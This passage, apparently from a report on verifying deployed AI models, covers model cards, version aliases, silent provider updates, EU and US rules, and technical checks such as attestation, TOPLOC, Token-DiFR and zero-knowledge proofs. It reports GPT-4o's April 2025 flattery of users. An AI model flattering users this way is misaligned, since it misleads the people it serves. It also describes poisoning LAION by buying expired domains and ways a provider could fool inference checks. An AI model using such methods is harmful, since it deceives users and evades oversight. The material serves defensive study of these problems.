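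Even with a higher AUC, a tester using membership inference could not establish the false-alarm rate, because that requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the text, and only the developer could train that model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* and recommend stronger kinds of evidence. An author can hide a random string in a text before publishing it, then test whether the model prefers that string to other random strings that the author generated but never published. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word also gives good evidence that it trained on the passage. These methods can show that a text was in the data but not that it was absent, so they cannot verify a claim such as "we did not train on the test set".

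### Datasets that change after release

Even someone with the dataset's official files may not have the data that the developer used. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could exploit this. When a listed domain expires, the attacker can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's images under the original captions. The researchers calculated that in 2022 someone could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

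A *content hash* lets users detect such a replacement. It is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file gives a different code. If the dataset's creators publish a hash for every image, users can discard images that no longer match. They will also lose harmless images that a website has resized or recompressed. The hash can't show that an image was harmless when the creators first listed it, or that a particular developer trained on it.

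LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion captioned images, shows why Gebru and colleagues asked about maintenance. In December 2023, David Thiel at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 published a cleaned edition, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 suspect links removed.

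The new edition did not change models that developers had already trained, and people who had downloaded the old list could still have it. A model card that gives only "LAION-5B" as the training data is therefore incomplete. It also needs the edition and the download date, because some of the listed images changed or disappeared from the web over time.

### Sorting ten statements

The table sorts ten statements from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. "From outside" means that someone could test the statement through the service. "With the weights" means that the test also requires the model's files.

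| Statement | Card | Testable? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop Fable from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks | Fable 5.1 | From outside | Send requests of that kind and record which ones the service blocks |
| Some requests about developing advanced language models go to an Opus model | Fable 5 | From outside | Send such requests and see which model the app names |
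| The model did best on Vending-Bench at high effort | Fable 5 | From outside | Run the test several times at each effort level |
| The model is better at new problems in mathematics and science | Fable 5.1 | From outside | Give it and the previous model the same new problems, while both are available |
| The model achieved the reported score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Opus 4.5 | From outside, by one organisation | The ARC Foundation has the puzzles and can repeat the test |
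| Fable and Mythos are the same model | Fable 5.1 | With the weights | Compare the two sets of files |
| The model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model | Opus 4.8 | With the weights | Test both models for dangerous skills without filters in the way |
| Anthropic trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Opus 4.5 | No | Only training records could settle it |
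| Anthropic did not train on the semi-private puzzles | Opus 4.5 | No | No set of answers can prove that something was absent from the data |
| One test had an unlimited token budget | Opus 4.8 | No | Only Anthropic's logs show how it ran the test |

A claim that outsiders can test is often easier to refute than to confirm. Even after a model has refused a thousand forbidden questions, one detailed answer would show that its safeguard doesn't always work. Repeating a benchmark can support the reported score, but it doesn't prove that the developer ran the test as described.

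Access to the weights would not help anyone check the statements about safeguards, because the safeguards run separately from the model. Only two statements in the table can't be checked without the weights, partly because Anthropic publishes so little about how its models are built. The Perspective card, by contrast, says the toxicity classifier is a convolutional neural network, which anyone with the model's files could check in minutes.

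### Why a monitor still needs the documents

Without documentation, someone monitoring an endpoint can detect that it has changed but has no stated behaviour to compare it with. For example, Anthropic explains that flagged requests about hacking sent to Fable may go to Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who hadn't read this could mistake the Opus 4.8 answers for a secret substitution. The same explanation would give users good reason to complain if Opus 4.8 started answering ordinary questions about cooking under the Fable name.

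Documents also help readers tell a fault from a matter of taste. Some users liked the flattery of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, but critics could call it a fault because it broke OpenAI's published rules.

The most useful statements in a model card are precise enough to test. A checker cannot measure a claim such as "advances the frontier in coding", but can test a reported score if the developer names the model version, effort level, token budget, safeguards and test questions. The checker can run the card's tests on the first day of using an endpoint and keep the answers. If the results differ from the card, the checker can ask the provider why before relying on the service. The checker can also compare later results with both the card and the first day's results.

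## Relying on version names, change notices and legal duties

A model card describes one version of a model, so a user who wants the documented behaviour has to request that version by name. A *snapshot* is a version that the developer intends to keep fixed, often with a date in its name. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a newer version.

### What a snapshot gives the user

On January 13, 2026, OpenAI pointed the voice model alias gpt-realtime-mini to a snapshot from December 15, 2025, according to its *Changelog*. Programs that used the alias got the newer model without any change to their code, while those that specified gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 kept the older one. Owners of the ones that kept the older model could run both versions on the same recordings and decide when to switch.

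Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that aliases may expose users to "silent updates in model behavior and pricing". The name mistral-medium-latest can be switched to the next generation of the model, and mistral-medium-3 can be switched to another version within its generation, but mistral-medium-3-5 keeps pointing to the same version.

Users can't always tell a snapshot from an alias by name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot", even though it follows whatever model ChatGPT is using and OpenAI updated it four times between June and November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version", but it lists only gpt-6-astra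 and doesn't specify whether that undated name can later point to a different model.

### What can change behind a fixed name

Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" of an existing model ID, but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It says that if a stable model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it changed what users got without breaking this promise.

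OpenAI has also changed the software around fixed models. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimising its inference stack, without changing the weights. It did not say in the announcement whether any answers had changed. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models encoded images and advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations. The fix made image-understanding results from release day outdated, although the model names stayed the same.

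None of these promises mentions numerical precision. Quantising a model alters its stored weights, so it would arguably break Anthropic's promise. OpenAI's assurance that "performance and behavior remain consistent" is vaguer, and a provider could argue that a lightly quantised copy meets it. If another company hosts a downloadable model, the developer's promises don't bind the host.

### The system_fingerprint field

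Some replies from OpenAI's API include system_fingerprint, a short code that represents "the backend configuration that the model runs with". OpenAI designed it to be used with the *seed*, a number that users can send to make the random choice of tokens repeatable. If the seed, settings and fingerprint match, the outputs should be mostly identical. OpenAI and Microsoft, which also serves OpenAI's models, both advise customers to watch the fingerprint for backend changes.

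In practice, the fingerprint field has been an unreliable sign of model changes. The forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique, making them fairly useless for tracking* describes four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo that returned one fingerprint three times and a different one once. A large service can run several configurations at the same time, so a new fingerprint may only mean that the request reached a different server. In another thread, *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, a developer reported getting no fingerprint.

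Both complaints are about older models, but users still cannot calculate the code themselves and have to trust OpenAI to change it whenever something important changes. An unfamiliar code is a good reason to run tests, but a familiar one is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### How much notice users get

The table compares the current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's policy comes from its *Model deprecations* and its page on model IDs, and Google's is for the Gemini API.

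| Company | Promise about a fixed version | Minimum notice | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Performance and behaviour "remain consistent" | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Fail |
| Anthropic | No updates to weights or configuration | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail with an error |
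| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | 2 weeks for previews, and 2 weeks before a "latest" alias moves | Sometimes go to a newer model |

Companies can shorten their notice periods. Around late 2024, Anthropic promised in *Model Deprecations* to give at least six months' notice and guaranteed access to each new model until a stated date at least a year away. In August 2025, it gave users of Claude Sonnet 3.5 only 76 days' notice. OpenAI's list doesn't fit its policy well either. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, although neither model is obviously a specialised variant.

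Google makes the weakest promise, which allowed it to redirect requests from one model to another in 2026. On October 8, it began sending requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash, and requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google's guide to model names had used gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on general release for only eight weeks. The next redirect, from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, is due on December 15, two weeks after Google announced it, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google's cloud platform, by contrast, typically returns an error when a program requests a retired model.

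An error is safer than a redirect for anyone who needs to know which model is answering. The error can stop a program from working, but its owner soon finds out why. A redirect keeps the program running, so an owner who missed the notice may not learn of the change for months.

### The Together AI redirect

On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It disclosed the redirect in its changelog and in a public list of active redirects, but a program that kept using the old name now got answers from a model with about twice as many parameters. The old name contained a version number, which might have led users to think that the model behind it would not change. Six days earlier, the company had redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324, whose name contains a date.

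Together AI's policy rules out automatic redirects in several cases, including when the new model's output style is materially different, its price is more than 10% higher, or its benchmark scores differ enough to affect which tasks it suits. In those cases the company offers both models for two weeks, and customers have to switch themselves. It classed the Mistral change as an upgrade within the "same lineage", while Chauvin and colleagues called the new model "entirely different". Both models come from Mistral but differ in weights and size, so a customer who had tuned prompts for the old one would have had good reason to test them again. Together AI says customers who still want the old model can run it on a dedicated endpoint.

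Other hosts also redirect old names. Cloudflare (2026) announced that from May 30 it would send requests for Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2.6, which cost more. It had planned to retire the older model on May 10, so customers got almost three extra weeks to test the new one.

### European rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, and for the systems that companies build with them. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to regulators on request. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before the rules began. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties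 unless the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that developers can use to meet these duties. Developers that sign this part of the code promise to update the form for new versions of a model and to keep old editions for ten years. One entry is for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available, such as a hash of its file or, for an online service, the address of the endpoint. The address does not show which model answers the requests sent to it.

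The Act's rules on general-purpose models would rarely apply to a host that quantises someone else's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power needed to train the original, and quantisation uses far less.

### European rules for high-risk systems

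The AI Act sets stricter rules for *high-risk* systems. These include software for uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit, and AI in some regulated products, including medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

Once the rules apply, a high-risk system will have to log events automatically, including those that help identify a substantial modification. The company that puts the system on the market must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

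Article 3 defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the company did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment.

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants using a language model, which it accesses through an alias. The model's provider points the alias to a different model version, and the tool's accuracy falls below the level given in its instructions. If the company had not planned for this change, it would probably have to assess the tool again, even though the provider made the change. If the tool still met every requirement and kept the same purpose, the change would not count as a substantial modification. The company therefore has to measure the effect of the change to find out whether it needs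 a new assessment.

### California and the FDA

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and can include the report in a system card. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is large enough to report. A developer could reasonably decide that a new system prompt or a retrained filter is too small a change to report.

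The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer sets out the changes in a *predetermined change control plan*, which federal law has explicitly provided for since December 2022. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned change, how they will develop and test it, and its benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

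For example, a manufacturer of software that detects tumours in scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the update only if it missed no more tumours than the previous version. The manufacturer could then make that change without a new application. It would usually need a new application to adapt the software to detect a different disease. The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change that the company specified in its original assessment is not a substantial modification.

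With a predetermined plan, a checker knows which changes and tests the manufacturer committed to in advance, which SB 53 does not provide. But such a plan depends on the device having a narrow purpose. A useful list of acceptable changes would be much harder to write for a chatbot that people use for everything from recipes to legal advice.

### Who checks, and whether users find out

| Rules | In force now? | Who checks | Must users hear about a small change? |
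|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | The European Commission's AI Office; the Commission has been able to issue fines since August 2026 | No |
| Code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | AI Office | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Companies assess many systems themselves, independent bodies assess some, and national authorities can investigate | No general duty, but the instructions must describe changes planned in advance |
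| SB 53 | Yes | California's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers | No |
| FDA change control plans | Yes, for devices with an authorised plan | The FDA, which reviews the plan and can inspect the manufacturer's records | It depends on the plan |

EU consumer law comes closer to requiring a notice. Under the Digital Content Directive, a company must clearly inform consumers if it changes a continuing digital service beyond what is necessary to keep it in line with the contract. Someone who uses a chatbot privately may therefore have a right to be told about such a change, but the directive does not give that right to a business that buys API access.

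### Contract terms to ask for

Most standard notice periods cover only the retirement of a model, so a business should ask for a contract that also requires notice of changes to the weights, precision, system prompt, filters and default settings. The provider may need to make urgent safety changes without warning, but it can agree to report them within a few days. The contract should also require that requests for a retired model fail unless the business has agreed to a replacement.

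The buyer can ask the provider to keep the old version available for a fixed period after releasing a new one, long enough to run both on the same work. A promise to preserve the weights is not enough, because customers can't send requests to a model in storage. Anthropic, for example, has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but that doesn't keep the models available to customers. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown date.

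Some providers disclose the precision at which they run a model. Together AI's *Changelog* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro with NVFP4 quantisation, which stores most weights in four bits each. A buyer should ask what precision is used on every server that may handle its requests, because a provider could run copies of a model at different precisions under one name.

To check any of this, the buyer needs a right to test. The contract should let the buyer send repeated test prompts from ordinary accounts, since a provider could treat a known test account differently, and keep the answers and show them to an outside expert. It should also set out what happens if the buyer finds an unexplained change, such as giving the provider a deadline to investigate and letting the buyer leave without a penalty. Small customers will rarely be able to negotiate such terms, but if they need a model that stays the same,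 they can download one and run it themselves.

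## Asking the provider for proof: signed weights, secure hardware and checkable inference

A contract can oblige a provider to serve a particular model, but the buyer still can't see whether the provider does. The provider can supply technical evidence, though some kinds take far more computing than others. Signing a model's files takes almost none and secure hardware slows a busy server by a few per cent, while a mathematical proof of an answer takes dozens of times as much computing as the answer itself.

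### Signed weights

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that developers can use to sign the weights they publish. The tool hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list with the publisher's private key. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes, compare them with the list and check the signature with the publisher's public key. Publishers who don't want to guard a private key for years can instead sign through Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an account, such as an email address, and records it in a public log.

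A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since they were signed with the publisher's credentials. The downloader still has to trust that nobody stole the key or broke into the account, and that the publisher described the model honestly. The signature also doesn't show whether the model was trained well.

The signature does not prove which model a remote server is running. A host can download a signed model, verify it, and then load a quantised copy or a different model. The signed hashes help its customers only if the host can also show what it has loaded.

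A provider can sign its answers as well as its files. *AEX* (2026) describes a scheme for signing API replies that works with existing services, even when a request passes through several companies. The scheme is deliberately weaker than a check on which model ran. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. That is true, but a customer who keeps the signed reply can at least show that the provider sent it.

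### Attestation from secure hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor, isolated from the rest of the machine and even from the machine's owner. Nvidia has built one into its data-centre graphics chips since the H100. The chip can produce an *attestation*, a signed report of what it has loaded, which a user can check in five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
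2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the firmware and software as they load. These hashes are the *measurements*. The measured software then hashes the model's weights before loading them.
3. The user sends a fresh random number, known as a *nonce*.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the nonce. The provider can't reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
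5. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurements with published hashes of the software and the weights.

Because the attestation report describes only one machine, a dishonest provider could obtain it from a genuine machine and send customers' questions to another. To prevent this, the protected software can create an encryption key pair and include a hash of the public key in the report. The user encrypts each question with the public key, so only the attested machine can read it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds a signature for every answer, covering the system prompt, inputs, model and output.

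If all these checks pass, the user knows that a genuine chip loaded particular software and weights. The user still has to trust the manufacturer, its keys and its firmware. Researchers have published physical attacks on secure hardware, so a provider with access to the machine may be able to forge the evidence. Someone also has to inspect the measured software, because a faulty program also has a valid hash. If Anthropic had attested its servers in August 2025, the reports would have correctly identified the running code without revealing that it was dropping Claude's most probable tokens.

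The cost is low, at least for small models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 with and without the protection:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without | With | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% lower |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% lower |
| Wait for first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% longer |
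| Wait for first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% longer |

Providers usually serve many customers at once and charge by the token, so the 2.88% figure matters most to them. The conference abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes the overhead as "modest", which is fair for this test. However, the largest models need many chips, and the test used only one, so it couldn't measure the overhead of protecting traffic between chips.

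Few customers of the big companies can get attested answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, Google and Amazon rent out secure hardware but don't offer attestation through the services that sell access to ready-made models, Vertex AI's model service and Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service. *Beyond Training* suggests that providers could offer attestation within two to three years if a regulator required it. Chips could be an obstacle. Song points out that Nvidia's scheme doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and Anthropic runs Claude on both.

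Smaller companies do sell attested inference. Tinfoil, Phala and Edgeless Systems (through its Privatemode service) run downloadable models on secure hardware and let customers check the attestation reports. Apple uses a similar method on its own chips for Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes hashes of its server software in a public log, and iPhones send requests only to servers whose software appears in that log. Apple designed the system to protect users' privacy, but it also shows that a company can publish hashes of its software without revealing the model.

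### Rerunning the calculation

A checker who has the weights can repeat the provider's calculation and compare the results. An exact comparison works only if both sides control every source of variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that does this by using a fixed random seed and identical software. Two H100 machines gave the same logits and tokens, to the last bit, in all 10,000 runs, but the logits differed by about one part in ten million between an H100 and the older A100. Most providers use varied hardware and batch sizes, which change the rounding, so a practical check has to tolerate small differences.

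#### TOPLOC: a record of internal activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposed that providers send a compact record of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of these numbers per token. Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest, which rounding affects less than small ones.

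The provider could list each value with its position, but TOPLOC saves space by finding a polynomial $P$ that passes through all of them:

$$P(i_j \bmod m)=v_j,\qquad j=1,\ldots,128$$

Here $v_j$ is a value, $i_j$ is its position and $m$ is a number chosen so that no two positions have the same remainder modulo $m$. A polynomial through 128 points needs 128 coefficients, at two bytes each. Including $m$, the record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the full activations.

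The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, finds the 128 largest activations in that run and compares them with the record. Computers store each activation in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for its size and a mantissa for its digits. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

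In tests on three models, rerunning the same model and prompt on different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Using a different model produced at least 125, and adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. TOPLOC had no false positives or false negatives, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at these experiments' error statistics, so the perfect score is somewhat optimistic. On a 13-billion-parameter model, creating the record added 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

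The perfect score also covered only the difference between 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Providers are more likely to save money by using 8-bit precision, where Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between honest and altered answers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect quantisation. When they instead fitted a detector to each model, they could detect 4-bit quantisation within a few tokens using the same kind of record.

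A more serious weakness is that a provider can write the answer with a cheap model, then run it through the expensive one to make a valid record. The record proves only that the named model processed the text. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save the provider little, since it would still have to run the named model. But they also say that a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, so the provider could still profit from the trick.

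#### Token-DiFR: the same seed, the same tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens directly. Much of today's serving software chooses a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. For token $i$ with logit $z_i$, at temperature $T$, the total is

$$s_i=z_i+T g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the random number. A checker who knows the seed can reproduce these numbers exactly. The checker runs the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, computes the totals at each position, and scores the provider's token $t$ by how far it fell short of the highest total:

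$$\delta=\max_i s_i-s_t$$

If both sides chose the same token, $\delta$ is zero. If the checker's totals were 5.02 for "cat" and 5.01 for "dog", and the provider chose "dog", then $\delta$ is 0.01. Rounding could easily explain a difference that small, but a $\delta$ of 3 would be much harder to explain. The checker caps extreme values of $\delta$, averages $\delta$ over many tokens, and compares the average with results from machines known to be running the model correctly.

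With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, counting only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when only the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8 bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest comparison group included several types of chip, but it could within a few thousand tokens when provider and checker used the same type.

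Token-DiFR is also hard to evade. Karvonen and colleagues tested a simpler check that measures only the average probability of the provider's tokens. A provider using a quantised model could pass this check by adjusting the temperature until the average matched the expected value. The same adjustment didn't work against Token-DiFR, because the seed almost fully determines each token.

The provider does no extra computation and sends only the answer. The checker runs the model once over each answer it checks, and a random sample is enough to find a fault that affects most answers. But the checker needs the weights, the provider's sampling code, and an API that accepts a seed. The seed doesn't matter at temperature zero, so anyone can already check a provider that hosts a downloadable model. However, a dishonest provider could run the right model at temperature zero and a different one at other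 settings.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, which compresses activations by multiplying them by a random matrix known to both sides. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation. In their hardest test, it reached an AUC of 0.999 with 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32. Like TOPLOC, it can't show which model generated the text.

An outsider can't use any of these reruns on a closed model such as Claude or GPT, but the developer can use them to check its own servers or those of a company it has licensed to host the model. Comparing tokens with a trusted rerun might have caught the 2025 Claude faults sooner than benchmark scores did.

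### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short code that, like a hash, fixes the weights without disclosing them. Each answer comes with a proof, which the user checks against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. The user doesn't need the weights or a graphics chip to do this.

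Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices. Suppose the provider claims that $AB=C$, where each matrix has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ steps. The checker can instead pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br)=Cr$$

which takes only about $3n^2$ steps. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$ and $C$ is wrong, the test passes by luck with probability at most $1/p$. For a prime near two billion, that is one chance in two billion. Real proof systems often use a related method, the *sumcheck protocol*, which tests polynomials at random points so that the user never has to see the matrices. For steps that aren't simple multiplication, such as the softmax, the provider proves that it read the right entries from a table.

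In 2024, a system called zkLLM made such proofs possible for fairly large models, but they were slow. Karvonen and colleagues report that, for a 13-billion-parameter model, it took 986 seconds to compute the commitment and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. Ong and colleagues calculated that a 2,000-token answer would take weeks at that speed, assuming separate work for every token. A provider can avoid this by waiting until the answer is complete and proving the whole text in one pass.

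Two systems from November 2026 do this on much larger models. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai built the other and describes it in detail in *Sable* (2026). The figures for FlashProve come mainly from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and those for zkLLM from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which tested it on a smaller model.

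| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Text covered | One pass | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Time to prove | 388 s | About 9 s per request, in batches of 24 | 92.5 s |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Time to check | 2.36 s | 21 s on one processor thread | 19 s on one processor core |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | Yes | No |

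FlashProve and Sable each ran on a single graphics chip. FlashProve uses only about 17 billion of Maverick's parameters for each token, which helps explain its speed. Its commitment takes 39 minutes to compute and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. FlashProve's overhead was about 72 times per chip compared with ordinary serving, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, but this ratio isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's because Solberg measured it against his own serving software. A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found slowdowns of roughly ten to a thousand times in other published systems that reported them.

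Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. He therefore recommends the current version for downloadable models and for auditors.

#### Whether the proof covers the real calculation

A proof needs a calculation with one exact answer, which ordinary serving software doesn't provide. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, and the converted model doesn't always produce the same words as the original. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable next token as the original 86.3% of the time. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

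This doesn't necessarily make the converted model worse. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But a provider would have to serve customers the converted model, because otherwise it would sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer.

Proofs also differ in how much they cover. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the most probable one after a given text. It can optionally check every token in a reply, but to a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. These comparisons come from Solberg, who has a competing system, but he also acknowledges that FlashProve has smaller proofs and hides the weights.

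Song's system, FlashProve-Next, leaves the provider's normal software in place. The software records its intermediate results, and the provider later proves that a random sample of them is correct to within a permitted rounding error. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, the chance that $k$ random checks find at least one error is

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k$$

If half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 checks all miss it is one in $2^{105}$, small enough to allow for a provider that retries a vast number of times. However, the guarantee doesn't cover errors below the chosen threshold. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% requires about 6.6 times as many checks per proof. Song accepts this gap, noting that a provider that mixed two models within each answer would have to keep both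 in memory and could save at most the permitted share of the cost, which is up to half at the default setting. The system is also at an early stage, and proving one answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

Other lightweight methods give up different protections. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes how a provider can commit to all its intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveal those along one path through the network. The user can check them in about 12 milliseconds, but the 3.4 MB proof includes some of the weights, which a closed developer would be reluctant to disclose. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that adds 0.97% to the provider's time on Llama 2 and lets the user check the result without a graphics chip.

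### How far a proof settles the matter

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that it is hard to know which model answered, and that cryptographic proofs "solve this problem". They come close to solving that narrow problem if the software is correct and the user has a commitment they can trust. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to check the mathematics behind FlashProve, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

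The commitment is the harder condition to meet. A proof connects an answer to a commitment, but someone still has to connect the commitment to a model's name. Anyone can compute Sable's commitment for Qwen2.5-32B from the public files. Only OpenAI could compute one for GPT-6.1 Sol, and users would have to trust that it had committed to the right model. Attestation has the same gap, which is why Cai and colleagues call for ways to distribute and verify model hashes. Developers of closed models rarely publish a commitment, although a suitable one needn't reveal anything about the weights.

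Even a commitment that users have to take on trust would make silent changes harder. If OpenAI published one and later changed the weights, it would have to publish a new commitment or it could no longer produce valid proofs. Customers of a reseller could also check that they were getting the same model as OpenAI's direct customers.

A proof about the weights leaves out much of what shapes an answer. It wouldn't distinguish Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2, which share one model. It also wouldn't have revealed the instruction that made Grok bring up South Africa in May 2025, unless xAI had committed to the system prompt too. FlashProve-Next covers hidden prompts and hidden reasoning, but not separate safety classifiers or the accuracy of web search results.

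None of these methods shows that a model behaves well. With proofs in place, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have required a new commitment, so users could have seen that the model had changed, but its flattering answers would still have come with valid proofs. Learning how a model behaves requires testing it. Proofs can make those tests more useful because an outside evaluator could test a committed model and users could then confirm that they were getting the same one. The results would still apply only if the prompt and filters were also the same.

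Proofs may still be practical if a provider proves only a sample of its answers. If proving an answer takes 72 times as much computing as generating it, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to the provider's computing. The user would have to choose which answers to check after receiving them, so that the provider couldn't know in advance which ones it would have to prove. If the provider had used another model for 10% of its answers, a user who demanded proof of 50 chosen at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of missing the substitution.

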